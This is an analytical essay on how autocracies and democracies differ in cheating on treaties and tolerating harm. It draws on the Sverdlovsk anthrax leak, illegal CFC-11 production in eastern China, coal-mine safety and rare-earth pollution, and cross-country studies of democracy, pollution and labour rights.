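The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but allows research on defences such as vaccines. It was meant to prevent disease released in war or by accident. The United States gave up little by signing, because President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Other members had no right to inspect a suspect laboratory and could only complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

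This made cheating attractive. A state that kept its programme would have a weapon that its rivals had abandoned, and a plant that grows anthrax for bombs can look much like a vaccine factory from outside. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built up a programme that Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, call unparalleled in scope. Part of it ran through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation.

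In April 1979, workers at a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, failed to replace a filter on a vent, and anthrax spores escaped. At least 68 people died. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten infected meat. The first reports in the West appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts went back to satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks near the facility. They concluded that a weapons plant had leaked, and the Reagan administration made the accusation a central part of its case that Moscow was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

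The accusation was correct, but the United States could not prove it. The American government had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. That charge turned out to be unsubstantiated, which made scientists more sceptical about Sverdlovsk. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who reviewed the evidence for the Central Intelligence Agency, judged the meat story plausible as late as 1989. Even proof of a leak would not have established a violation, because the convention allows defensive research with small amounts of anthrax.

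The truth came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, told President Bush that the leak had come from a weapons facility. Meselson then led a team to the city. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and that livestock had died further along the same line. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, while American analysts thought it was pounds. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who had defected, said the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

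According to Yeltsin, the head of the KGB had arranged for the Sverdlovsk production to be scrapped after the accident, but the laboratories moved elsewhere. Wampler and Blanton report that a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days. The government continued the program even though the leak had killed dozens of Soviet citizens, and it hid the cause from the people living nearby, as it had after the Kyshtym explosion.

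Sverdlovsk is strong evidence that autocracies cheat on agreements with democracies. However, the Soviet Union did give up atmospheric testing, where other countries would have noticed a violation. Its leaders also knew that Soviet reporters and courts could not expose a secret programme. A democracy would probably find it harder to hide a programme of that size for so long, though the hundreds of secret radiation releases at American sites show that it could hide a lot.

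### The Montreal Protocol (1987)

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol required its members to cut production in stages, and later amendments turned the cuts into a full phase-out. Rich countries produced most CFCs at first, and poorer members received ten extra years to comply.

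Poorer countries had reason to stay out of the Montreal Protocol, since joining meant giving up a cheap technology to solve a problem that others had largely caused. Neumayer (2002), in *Do democracies exhibit stronger international environmental commitment?*, notes that most of them waited to see what the rich countries would offer. In 1988, 18 of the protocol's 29 parties were developed countries.

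Two provisions of the Montreal Protocol gave countries more reason to join. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and later rules stopped exports to them and imports of goods such as refrigerators that contained CFCs, so a country outside the treaty would lose much of its market. In 1990 the members also agreed to create a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover poorer countries' extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, and every country eventually ratified it. By 2026 China had phased out about 720,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, more than half of the developing countries' total, according to a Chinese vice minister quoted in *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026)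 by Xinhua, the state news agency.

Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production, but scientists can check the totals because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere. Two networks measure them at 13 remote sites. By 2010 every country reported that it had stopped making CFC-11, which foam makers had used to blow bubbles into insulation. Its concentration should then have fallen faster each year, as the gas left in old foam and equipment leaked out. Instead the decline slowed after 2012, and in 2018 scientists announced that somebody was probably making the gas again.

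Much of the CFC-11 was coming from eastern China. Monitoring stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded plumes with high concentrations when the wind blew from there. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used weather models to trace the plumes mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* that its investigators had already found widespread illegal use among Chinese foam makers, many of them in the same area. Cheating was profitable because CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal substitutes. This evidence points to companies that evaded the rules and officials who failed to stop them, rather than to a secret state programme like the Soviet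 one.

The emissions soon fell. The table's estimates come from *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) by NOAA, the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency.

| CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year | 2008–2012 | 2014–2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56,000 | 70,000 | 52,000 |
| Eastern China | 7,200 | 15,000 | 5,000 |

Each global figure could be wrong by about 10,000 tonnes, so the more precise estimates for eastern China show the rise and fall more clearly. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% (±30 percentage points) of the global decline. The source of the rest is unknown because the networks do not cover much of the world. Exposure probably helped to stop the production, but it may not have been the only cause. Emissions of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China was already falling during 2017–2018, and the announcement came only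 in May 2018. Foam made with the illegal gas will keep leaking it for decades.

A treaty that depends on air monitoring also needs funding for the stations. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the Antarctic ozone hole was recently among the smallest in decades, but that the World Meteorological Organization says the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

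### Who joins treaties and who performs

Statistical studies of environmental treaties cover many more countries, though they concern pollution and conservation, not weapons. Neumayer examined which countries had signed or ratified four agreements by about the end of 2000, controlling for income and population. Countries that Freedom House rated "not free" were 42 percentage points less likely than free countries to have signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. For an amendment that tightened the Montreal Protocol, the gap between the least and most democratic groups was 25 to 35 points, depending on which of three other indices Neumayer used. Only the agreement on trade in hazardous chemicals showed no significant difference. The results were similar without the rich countries, all of which are democracies in that study.

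Signing a treaty is a weak test of commitment because a government can sign without doing anything further. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 and never ratified it, yet it counts as committed on Neumayer's measure. A better test in the same study is whether members of the convention on trade in endangered species file the reports it requires. The share of required reports filed was about 23 percentage points lower among countries rated "not free" than among free countries. Filing reports still doesn't show that a country protects the environment, and Neumayer expected democracy to have a weaker effect on the environment itself, which takes years to change and depends on much that governments cannot control.

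*National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (Bättig and Bernauer, 2009) compared climate promises with results in 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. Its index of commitment runs from 0 to 1 and covers whether and how fast a country ratified the climate treaties, whether it reported on time and whether it paid its dues. Moving from China's level of democracy to Canada's raised commitment by about 19%. The same change improved the score for carbon dioxide emissions per person by only 6%, and democracy had no detectable effect on whether those emissions were rising or falling. Democracies did worse on another index, which judged emissions relative to a country's income. They had particular trouble with transport, perhaps because voters resist limits on driving. Rich democracies were especially likely to promise more than they delivered.

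Individual countries can also differ greatly from the averages. China and the United States had similar commitment scores (0.65 and 0.63), but greenhouse gas emissions per person grew by 4.4% a year in China and 0.1% in the United States. Much of that difference comes from China's rapid growth from a low base, so it is weak evidence of either government's sincerity.

Spilker's *Helpful Organizations* (2012) covers only outcomes, in 114 developing countries from 1970 to 2000. Each additional membership of an international organisation was associated with about 1% lower sulphur dioxide and carbon dioxide emissions per person. Regime type made no difference, whether measured on the Polity scale or in two alternative ways. Spilker suggests that organisations pass on technology, money and know-how, and that citizens of poor democracies may have more urgent demands than clean air.

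The result is limited evidence about regime type because Spilker's method compares each country with itself over time, so a country that stayed autocratic throughout adds little to the estimate for democracy. Membership might also reflect something else, such as a government opening its economy to cleaner imported technology. Oddly, environmental organisations had little effect, while military alliances and broad regional bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had more. Spilker takes this as a sign that clean countries were not simply choosing to join green organisations.

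The studies support the claim that democracies are more willing to make environmental promises, but the evidence that they deliver cleaner results is much weaker. In poor countries, help with technology and money can matter more than regime type.

### Conditions for an agreement that holds

Three treaties are too few to prove a rule, but the two that held had features that the biological convention lacked.

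| | Test ban | Biological weapons | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm each side feared for itself** | Fallout, and the blame for it | Slight in peacetime | Ultraviolet light everywhere |
| **Violations visible from outside** | Yes | No | Yes, after some years |
| **Cost of staying out** | Bad publicity | Almost none | Lost trade and no aid |
| **Outcome** | Signatories kept it, but two nuclear powers stayed out | Soviet Union cheated | Universal membership, one large violation |

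Whether a harm also reaches the leaders matters most in an autocracy. Bättig and Bernauer note that members of a ruling elite can move away from local pollution, which weakens their interest in reducing it. A thinner ozone layer affects them wherever they live. The Sverdlovsk leak killed people in one part of one city and never threatened the leaders in Moscow.

Detection from outside reduces the gain from cheating, because a rival that notices can respond before the cheater has built up a lead. It also avoids disputes over inspectors, since sampling air over South Korea doesn't require the suspect's permission. A comparable trace is hard to find for AI, a problem that has recurred in talks between rival states since 2023. The CFC-11 case also shows that detection can be slow. Illegal production went on for about five years before scientists announced it. That delay was tolerable for foam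 production but might not be in a race where a lead of a few months is valuable.

Penalizing countries that stay out of an agreement keeps them from profiting while members restrain themselves. The 1963 test ban imposed almost no penalty, and France and China kept testing above ground. The Montreal Protocol both penalized countries that stayed out and offered money, and China joined soon after members agreed on the fund. Either the penalty or the money might have been enough alone, but the timing suggests that the money mattered to China.

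The agreements also differed in how much states had to give up. The test ban let weapons laboratories keep testing underground, and CFC makers could switch to other chemicals. Only the biological convention required a government to close a strategic programme it still wanted, and that government, the Soviet Union, secretly continued the programme.

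## 1990–2020: Coal mines and rare earths in China, India and the United States

Coal and rare earths (metals used in magnets, lasers and missiles) can be used to test whether a regime's tolerance of harm is fixed. Weapons plants and treaties do not allow this test, but each of these industries ran for decades under the same regime. China was an autocracy throughout and the United States a democracy. India was a democracy until V-Dem reclassified it as an autocracy in the late 2010s. All three governments treated coal as strategic because their power stations and steelworks depended on it. If an autocracy's tolerance of harm were fixed, deaths in Chinese mines should have stayed high for as long as the regime lasted.

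### Deaths in coal mines

In the 1990s, accidents killed about 6,000 Chinese coal miners a year, according to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. India lost about 130 a year. The United States lost about 45, according to the federal mine safety agency's official count, *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*. The table adjusts for how much coal each country mined. Its later figures come from *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (Wright 2021).

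| Deaths per million tonnes | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | about 5 | about 0.5 | about 0.05 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.019 |

China's rate fell more than fiftyfold and reached the same level as India's. India's rate fell fivefold and kept falling while V-Dem's rating of Indian democracy declined.

Part of the early gap with India came from the way each country mines. *Analysis on accident types of coal mine* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that open pits produced 94% of India's coal in 2020, while 93.5% of China's mines were underground, where gas explodes and roofs collapse. In the United States, about 63% of coal deaths since 1983 happened underground, although underground mines now produce only 38% of the coal. By this rough measure, underground mines have nearly three times as many deaths per tonne as open pits, which would still leave much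 of the tenfold gap of the 1990s unexplained.

Indian statistics also miss many deaths, because accidents in illegal mines are difficult to count. Around the city of Dhanbad in 2019, more than 1,000 illegal mines produced 17–20 million tonnes a year, compared with 27.5 million from the legal ones.

Deaths per tonne measure how many miners die to produce a country's coal, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous a miner's job is. Wang and colleagues put the Chinese workforce at about 4 million in 2020, when 225 miners died, or 5.6 per 100,000. The American rate for 2018–2020, calculated from MSHA's figures, was 12.7 per 100,000. Even if China had only half as many miners, the two rates would be about equal. An American miner produces roughly eight times as much coal as a Chinese miner, so the same death rate per miner gives a much lower American rate per tonne.

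### How China's death rate fell

For most of the 1990s the Chinese government put output first. Provincial and city officials won promotion largely by raising economic growth, the economist Raymond Fisman explains in *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an American Economic Association interview. At a December 2004 hearing, printed as the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Coal Mine Safety in China* (2005), the chairman said the government had some control over the large state mines but virtually none over the small private ones, where most of the fatal accidents happened. Many small mines used primitive equipment and bribed their inspectors. So the high death rate was also partly due to weak state capacity, which a poor democracy could have had too.

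Policy changed in the early 2000s under President Hu Jintao and Prime Minister Wen Jiabao, a geologist by training. Closing small mines probably mattered most. Local governments that depended on these mines for income often resisted, but the number of coal mines in China fell from more than 80,000 in the mid-1990s to about 4,700 in 2021. The closures went further than experts had expected. Dave Feickert, a mine safety adviser from New Zealand, told the 2004 hearing that China was "not about to close all their small mines". A Chinese expert quoted there thought the country would need decades to reach the safety levels of rich countries.

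The remaining mines became safer as well. New rules forced companies to install equipment that drains gas from the coal before it can explode, and the coal boom of the 2000s gave them the money to pay for it. Machines replaced men at the coal face, and new open pits in Inner Mongolia produced a growing share of the coal. The government also raised the compensation companies owed for each death. Workers became harder to find, and parents with one son didn't want him in a dangerous mine, so mines had to offer safer jobs to attract workers.

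From 2004 Beijing also tied officials' careers to workplace deaths. It set a national target for reducing them and divided it among the provinces, giving each an annual "death ceiling". In Fisman's example, the leaders of a province with a ceiling of 1,300 could report 1,300 deaths without consequences, but would probably miss their next promotion if they reported 1,301. Reported workplace deaths in all industries fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012.

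Wright concludes that economic development, the labour market and the health of the coal industry were all important, but that state commitment was central to at least the speed and size of the improvement. That seems right, because wealth alone would have brought improvement more slowly.

Enforcement was even weaker for firms with connections in government. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, found that Chinese companies with a former senior official among their top executives had higher worker death rates and few if any safety inspections. After a fatal accident, the well-connected executives tended to leave and the share price fell. They infer that connections helped a firm avoid the cost of complying with safety rules but did not protect it after workers died.

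### The United States at a similar income

At a similar level of income, the United States accepted more deaths per tonne of coal than China did during its clean-up. By Angus Maddison's estimates, Chinese income per head in 2008 was close to the American level of 1929. Accidents killed 2,187 American coal miners in 1929, about 4 for every million tonnes mined. China's official rate in 2008 was about 1.2.

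The comparison favours China, which could buy safety equipment that had not been invented in 1929. Peter McNestry, a British mine safety specialist, told the 2004 hearing that Britain had usually taken one to three decades to find a remedy after an explosion, and that China could skip this delay because the remedies already existed. A country that industrialises late should therefore have safer mines at the same income, whatever its regime.

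American safety laws usually followed disasters. An explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 miners in December 1907, and in 1910 Congress created a Bureau of Mines, which had no power to inspect mines until 1941. After 119 men died at West Frankfort, Illinois, in 1951, a law of 1952 let federal inspectors close some dangerous mines but exempted the smallest ones. The law did little to reduce the risk to each miner. According to MSHA, there were 1.3 deaths per thousand miners in 1953 and 1.5 in 1969.

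The stronger law came in 1969, after an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners and some 40,000 miners in the state went on strike over black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. The law required regular inspections of every underground mine, introduced fines and limited dust. By 1979 the death rate was down to 0.55 per thousand, though this overstates the gain a little because MSHA began to count office workers in 1973. Growth in open-pit mining also helped lower the rate.

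More than sixty years therefore passed between Monongah and an effective law. American miners could strike, vote and sue throughout, and these freedoms eventually produced strict rules. China, which allows no independent trade unions, made a larger cut in mining deaths in less than twenty years.

Accident statistics leave out dust disease, which China and the United States have both controlled less well than accidents. By the end of 2018 China had recorded about 870,000 cases across all industries. In central Appalachia, doctors who screened working miners found black lung in about a fifth of those with 25 years or more underground. The disease takes years to appear, so it puts much less pressure on politicians than an explosion does.

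### Whether to believe the Chinese figures

The death ceilings gave Chinese officials a strong reason to falsify their figures. Fisman and the economist Yongxiang Wang tested for this by dividing each province's reported deaths by its ceiling. Accurate figures would produce ratios spread smoothly on both sides of 1, but the reported ratios bunched at exactly 1 and just below it, with very few just above. Figures for the first three quarters of each year showed no bunching, so officials seem to have adjusted the totals as the deadline approached. Fisman does not claim that deaths went unreported, since officials could also move a death into a category that didn't count, as Chicago's police reportedly did with some homicides.

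Other evidence does point to concealment. Xinhua's *41 sentenced to jail for major mining accidents in north China* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a court in Shanxi, China's main coal province, jailed 41 people over 48 fatal mining accidents that killed 54 workers between 2006 and 2022. Some defendants had failed to report accidents, which delayed rescues. Most of the accidents killed one person, and single deaths are the easiest to hide.

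A much larger accident earlier that year showed how a mine could deceive inspectors. On 22 May 2026 a gas explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi killed 82 people and left two missing. The notice at the entrance listed 124 miners underground, but *82人遇难2人失联* (Wang 2026), a Beijing News video reconstruction, put the real number at twice that. According to Xinhua's *山西又一干部涉82死矿难被查* (2026), the company kept one set of mine plans for inspectors and another for its own use. It hid unregistered tunnels behind false doors made of wire mesh and sacking, which workers sprayed with concrete and smeared with coal dust when inspectors came. The company left the coal from those tunnels out of its output figures and tax returns. Regulators had fined the mine for hidden tunnels in 2025, but it kept using them.

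Massey Energy, an American company, had done something similar at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia before an explosion killed 29 miners there in 2010. It recorded hazards in internal production reports but left them out of the safety log that inspectors read, and staff warned miners underground when inspectors arrived. American prosecutors tried Massey's chief executive in open court, and he served a year in prison. After Liushenyu, by contrast, the Communist Party began investigating its own officials. *In China's coal country, party chief called to account* (Zhang, 2026) reports that they included the local chief, who had inspected the mine a few months earlier. ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026) reports that the inquiry reached the head of mine safety for all of Shanxi, though the party's notice gave no details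 of the alleged offences. In July the government also launched a national campaign against illegal mining and falsified safety records, according to Global Times' *China launches multi-agency campaign to crack down on illegal mining* (2026).

Hidden deaths make China's true death rate uncertain, but they cannot account for the fall in the official rate. China mined 3.7 billion tonnes of coal in 2020. At five deaths per million tonnes, about 18,700 miners would have died that year, and officials would have had to hide all but 225 of those deaths. Concealment was also common before the improvement. An expert at a Chinese mining university estimated the true rate around 2003 at 12 per million tonnes, roughly three times the official one. If officials still missed two deaths out of three in 2020, the true rate that year was about 0.2, one-sixtieth of the 2003 estimate. Wright also judges it almost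 impossible that there was no remarkable improvement.

### Rare earths

Rare earths are fairly common in the earth's crust, but rich deposits are scarce and usually contain radioactive thorium. Separating the metals from one another takes large quantities of acid and leaves contaminated wastewater. Rare earths became strategic because they are essential to the strongest permanent magnets, which are used in electric motors, wind turbines and guided weapons.

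The Mountain Pass mine in the Californian desert supplied most of the world's rare earths from the 1960s to the 1980s. A pipeline carried its wastewater about 22 km to evaporation ponds on a dry lake. Between 1984 and 1998, some 60 spills from the pipeline and plant released about 2.3 million litres of water containing radium and thorium. The operator did not report all of them. The local district attorney sued, and the owner paid more than a million dollars in fines and settlements. The separation plant closed in 1998. Mining stopped in 2002, when the old waste pond was full and low prices gave the owner little reason to build another.

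By then the industry and most of its pollution had moved to China. The largest deposit, Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia, is an iron mine whose ore also contains rare earths. Plants in Baotou process the ore and pump the waste into an unlined reservoir of about 10 square kilometres, around 10 km from the Yellow River. Crops failed and livestock died in nearby villages, and many residents left. In southern China, miners poured chemicals into hillsides to wash out the rare earths. This stripped the slopes and polluted streams.

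Lax standards made Chinese rare earths cheaper. In 2012 Chinese officials estimated that restoring the mined land around Ganzhou, in Jiangxi province, would cost 38 billion yuan, about six times the profit Jiangxi's whole rare earth industry had made the year before. The damage had built up over decades, so the cost isn't directly comparable with one year's profit, but the mines would have earned far less if they had paid for restoration as they went along.

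China's other advantages may have mattered as much. Iron sales covered much of the cost of mining at Bayan Obo, so its rare earths were almost a by-product, although the ore at Mountain Pass was richer. Clays in southern China held heavy rare earths, which Mountain Pass mostly lacked. The Chinese state paid for research into separation chemistry from the 1970s and refunded taxes on exports from 1985. Chinese output overtook American output in the late 1980s, a decade before the spills closed the Californian plant. Strict enforcement therefore sped up the American decline but did not start it. Mountain Pass reopened in 2012 with a much cleaner plant, but its owner went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed and the plant had trouble reaching full production.

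China then set pollution limits for the industry in 2011, closed many illegal mines and merged the remaining mines into six state-controlled groups. It also cut export quotas sharply in 2010 and defended them as environmental protection. The World Trade Organization ruled against the quotas in 2014, partly because China had not placed similar limits on its own factories. The environmental damage was real, but the quotas also pushed foreign manufacturers to move to China.

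As the southern mines closed, companies took the same leaching method to Myanmar. In satellite images from 2022, the campaign group Global Witness counted more than 2,700 leaching pools at almost 300 sites in Kachin State, where militias controlled much of the territory. Most of the output went to China for processing. The Chinese government had become less willing to accept this pollution at home, but still accepted it in a neighbouring country too weak to regulate it.

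The United States did much the same in the 1990s and 2000s, when it bought Chinese rare earths and left the waste in Baotou. Even after Mountain Pass restarted in 2018, its new owner, MP Materials, shipped the partly processed ore to China for years. Washington did not spend serious money to bring the whole process home until 2025, when China restricted exports. That July, the Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials and guaranteed a price nearly twice the market level. Mountain Pass now recycles most of its water and stores its waste dry.

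The American government also loosened a rule in response to its rival, which is a condition for a race to the bottom. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced emergency procedures that cut environmental reviews of mining and energy projects on public land from a year or more to at most 28 days. Limits on pollution stayed the same, but regulators and the public had much less time to find problems before approval.

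### Who set the priority in each country

In China the central leadership decided how much harm was acceptable, and it changed its mind about coal deaths and rare earth waste without a change of regime. That reversal is the best evidence for authoritarian environmentalism, the idea that governments can clean up faster when they don't have to consult. Fine-particle pollution also fell by about 40% in the seven years after Beijing set targets in 2013. A cut of that size took the United States around three decades after its Clean Air Act of 1970.

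Public pressure mattered in China too. Fisman says that anger over workplace deaths was growing before the ceilings came in, and Chinese newspapers widely reported mine disasters in the early 2000s. But an autocrat can choose which complaints to answer and when. Villagers who opposed the Baotou reservoir had less influence than newspaper readers shocked by three explosions in 2005 that each killed more than a hundred miners.

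The same system makes it hard for the leaders to learn whether local officials are obeying them. Those officials adjusted air pollution readings much as they adjusted death counts. The economist Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that reported dust pollution rose by about a third as soon as the central government replaced local readings with automatic monitors in the 2010s. Acting quickly can also harm people whom nobody consulted. In the winter of 2017, officials in northern China banned coal stoves before they had connected enough homes to gas, leaving families and schoolchildren without heat until the environment ministry relented.

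In the United States, Congress, striking miners, a county prosecutor and the courts each forced standards up at some point, against resistance from mining companies and their allies. Standards rose more slowly this way, but no single office could quickly reverse them, and even the emergency procedures of 2025 faced legal challenges in open court. In India, the state had nationalised most coal mining by 1973, and its company then expanded open pits, mainly to raise output. As a result, fewer miners died, but far more villagers lost land.

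China's priority on mine safety remains easier to reverse. After power cuts in the autumn of 2021, Beijing ordered mines to produce as much coal as they could. The official death rate rose from 0.044 per million tonnes in 2021 to 0.094 in 2023, though changes in counting may explain some of the rise. It fell back to 0.059 in 2024. Even the 2023 rate was about a fiftieth of the rate in the 1990s. An autocracy's tolerance of harm can therefore fall, but it can rise again within months if the leaders decide they need the output more.

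## 1992–2025: Studies of democracy, pollution and labour rights across countries

The histories of coal and rare earths cover three countries, which differ in many ways besides regime type. Since the early 1990s, economists and political scientists have tried to account for such differences by comparing a hundred or more countries, usually with a regression. For each country and year, they take a measure of harm (sulphur dioxide per person, for example), a democracy score, and controls, which are other likely causes of the harm, such as income and population. The regression estimates how much the harm changes with the democracy score when the controls stay the same. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it.

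Most early studies concluded that democracies were cleaner. Larger studies have since found little consistent difference, or have linked part of the difference to imports.

### Pollution

The argument that ruling elites resist environmental rules because of the cost to themselves goes back at least to a 1992 article by the economist Roger Congleton. In *Democracy and the Environment* (1998), Manus Midlarsky used six measures to test whether democracies do better on the environment. More democratic countries did worse on deforestation, carbon dioxide and soil erosion by water. They did better only on the amount of protected land, and did not differ significantly on fresh water or chemical damage to soil.

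Later studies were more favourable to democracy. Kinda (2019), in *Democracy and Environmental Quality*, reports that Barrett and Graddy (2000) linked political and civic freedoms to less sulphur dioxide but found no effect on water pollution. Li and Reuveny (2006) found that democracy reduced all five kinds of environmental damage they studied, including deforestation and carbon dioxide emissions, for which Midlarsky had found the opposite.

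*Effects of political institutions on air quality* (Bernauer and Koubi, 2009) used measurements of sulphur dioxide in the air of 107 cities in 42 countries between 1971 and 1996. More democratic countries had cleaner air, and among democracies, presidential systems did better than parliamentary ones. Countries with stronger labour unions had dirtier air, perhaps because unions defend jobs in polluting plants. The measurements are a strength of the study, but they cover few cities and no rural areas.

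Kammerlander (2022), in *Economic Growth and Pollution in different Political Regimes*, reports that most publications find democracies cleaner, but sees no consensus. One reason is an earlier and much broader test, *Are Democracies Cleaner?* (Kammerlander and Schulze, 2020), which ran the same analysis for eleven air pollutants in 137 countries from 1970 to 2012. It found no consistent evidence that democracies were cleaner, even among rich countries, and concluded that studies of a single pollutant are doubtful.

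If democracy affected none of the eleven pollutants, and researchers accepted any result that chance would produce one time in twenty, the probability of at least one false finding in eleven independent tests would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. The true figure is lower because the same chimneys emit several pollutants, so the results are correlated. Even so, a researcher who studies only one pollutant could easily pick a misleading one.

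The choice of pollutant also matters because different pollutants harm different people. Sulphur dioxide hurts those who live near the source, and power stations can remove most of it with equipment that rich countries have used for decades. Carbon dioxide harms the whole world and is much harder to capture. Voters therefore have more reason to demand cuts in sulphur dioxide, which may be why studies of it provide some of the best evidence that democracies pollute less.

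### Income, corruption and change over time

Income is hard to separate from regime type because most rich countries are democracies. Many economists expected pollution to rise as a poor country industrialises and to fall once it can afford clean air, a pattern they call the environmental Kuznets curve. Kammerlander reads the literature as showing that no such curve holds for all pollutants. Researchers who assume the wrong curve can mistake part of the effect of income for an effect of democracy.

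Results can also differ by income group. Kammerlander describes a 2011 study by Arvin and Lew in which democracy was associated with more carbon dioxide and water pollution in middle-income countries but made no significant difference in rich ones.

Controlling for other variables can also hide part of democracy's effect. Kinda studied 122 countries from 1960 to 2008 and found that democracy improved air quality directly, especially in developed countries. But democracies also attracted more domestic investment and had less inequality, and both raised pollution. Lower inequality may raise pollution because poorer people tend to spend more of any extra income on energy. A study that controls for investment and inequality will measure only the direct benefit, so it will make democracies look cleaner than they are.

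Corruption seems to matter too. Povitkina's *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (2018) found that more democratic countries had lower carbon dioxide emissions only where corruption was low. In very corrupt countries, democracies did no better than autocracies. Corruption was also a problem at the small Chinese coal mines that bribed their inspectors.

Studies also differ in whether they compare countries with one another or follow each country over time. Sweden and Saudi Arabia differ in oil, climate and history as well as regime type, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of regime type. Comparing South Korea before and after it became a democracy in the late 1980s avoids this problem, but few countries change regime, and pollution may take decades to respond.

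Comparing countries with each other can give a different answer from tracking changes within them. Clulow's *Democracy, electoral systems and emissions* covers 147 countries and reports lower emissions in democracies than in non-democracies. Escher and Walter-Rogg (2023), in *The Effects of Democratic and Nondemocratic Institutions on CO2 Emissions*, cite Clulow as evidence that the two approaches can differ. They also cite a 2022 study by Selseng and colleagues that found no effect of any of five kinds of democratic quality on climate outcomes over time.

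Escher and Walter-Rogg analysed 66 democracies and 69 autocracies separately, using data from 1990 to 2020. In the democracies, emissions developed more favourably over the long term where civil society was more active and social groups had more equal access to power. In the autocracies, local and regional democracy was associated with lower long-term emissions, and equality with smaller yearly increases. Military influence weakened these effects, while a leader's dependence on a ruling party strengthened the effect of equality. Autocracies therefore differ in ways that can't be seen from a single democracy score.

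### Offshoring of pollution

Imports may explain part of the advantage that democracies do have. A country offshores pollution when it consumes goods whose production pollutes another country, as the United States did by importing Chinese rare earths. Bernauer, Böhmelt and Henninger (2025), in *Shifting environmental pollution abroad contributes to lower emissions in democracies*, studied this for greenhouse gases in 161 countries from 1990 to 2015, using trade tables that link each country's consumers to the foreign industries that supply them.

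Democracies offshored more emissions, even with income and population held equal. A rise from 0.22 to 0.86 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index was associated with about 17,700 tonnes more offshored emissions a year, averaged over a country's possible trading partners. That is about two-thirds of a standard deviation across countries.

Bernauer and colleagues then found that, among the more democratic countries, those that offshored heavily emitted about 1.75 tonnes less per person at home than those that offshored little. Among the less democratic countries, the gap was about 0.75 tonnes. The one-tonne difference between these gaps (uncertainty range 0.45 to 1.55) is roughly a sixth of the world's average emissions per person.

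The word "contributes" in their title implies a causal effect that the method can't establish. A country that moves from manufacturing to services will import more goods and emit less at home, even if no company has moved abroad to escape strict rules. The result held when they compared each country with itself over time, which rules out some other explanations but not a shift to services. The economist Arik Levinson found that American factories cut their air pollution between 1987 and 2001 mainly through cleaner technology, and that imports explained only a small part of the drop.

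Still, offshoring fits the theory of why democracies protect people, because people who live near a foreign smelter can't vote in the importing country. The exporting government shares the responsibility because it let the factories in. If only harm inside its borders is counted, a democracy may seem unwilling to accept harm in general when it is only unwilling to accept harm to its own people.

### Labour rights

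Researchers can test directly for a race to the bottom in labour rights by checking whether one country's standards fall when its competitors' standards do. Davies and Vadlamannati did this for 148 countries between 1985 and 2002 in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011, final version 2013). They used an index by the political scientist Layna Mosley that covers 37 kinds of violation of workers' collective rights, such as limits on the right to strike. Higher scores mean better protection. The index leaves out minimum wages and working conditions, so it does not measure injuries.

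For each country and year, Davies and Vadlamannati calculated the average labour rights score of all the other countries, giving large economies more weight because governments probably pay more attention to them. When this average fell by one point, the country's own score fell by 0.41 points. A one-standard-deviation fall in the average lowered the country's score by 3.8%, or by 5.1% among countries whose rights were already weak.

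Most of the effect came from weaker enforcement, as governments kept their labour laws but let employers break them. Ratifying international labour conventions was associated with better laws but worse practice. Davies and Vadlamannati add that a race can occur even if investors don't prefer weak labour rights, as long as politicians believe they do.

Scores could also move together because countries are all improving. Davies and Vadlamannati call the pattern a race to the bottom because scores fell over the period, but the fall could have had a shared cause, such as a debt crisis or more thorough reporting of violations. The usual safeguard is to give each year its own baseline, which removes anything that affected all countries at once. When Davies and Vadlamannati did this, the estimated effect changed from 0.41 to −5.8.

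They attribute the reversal to arithmetic. Each country is left out of its own comparison group, so a country with good rights is automatically compared with a lower average than a country with bad rights is. That is a good reason to distrust the −5.8, but the 0.41 is still protected only against a steady trend, not against shocks that many countries shared.

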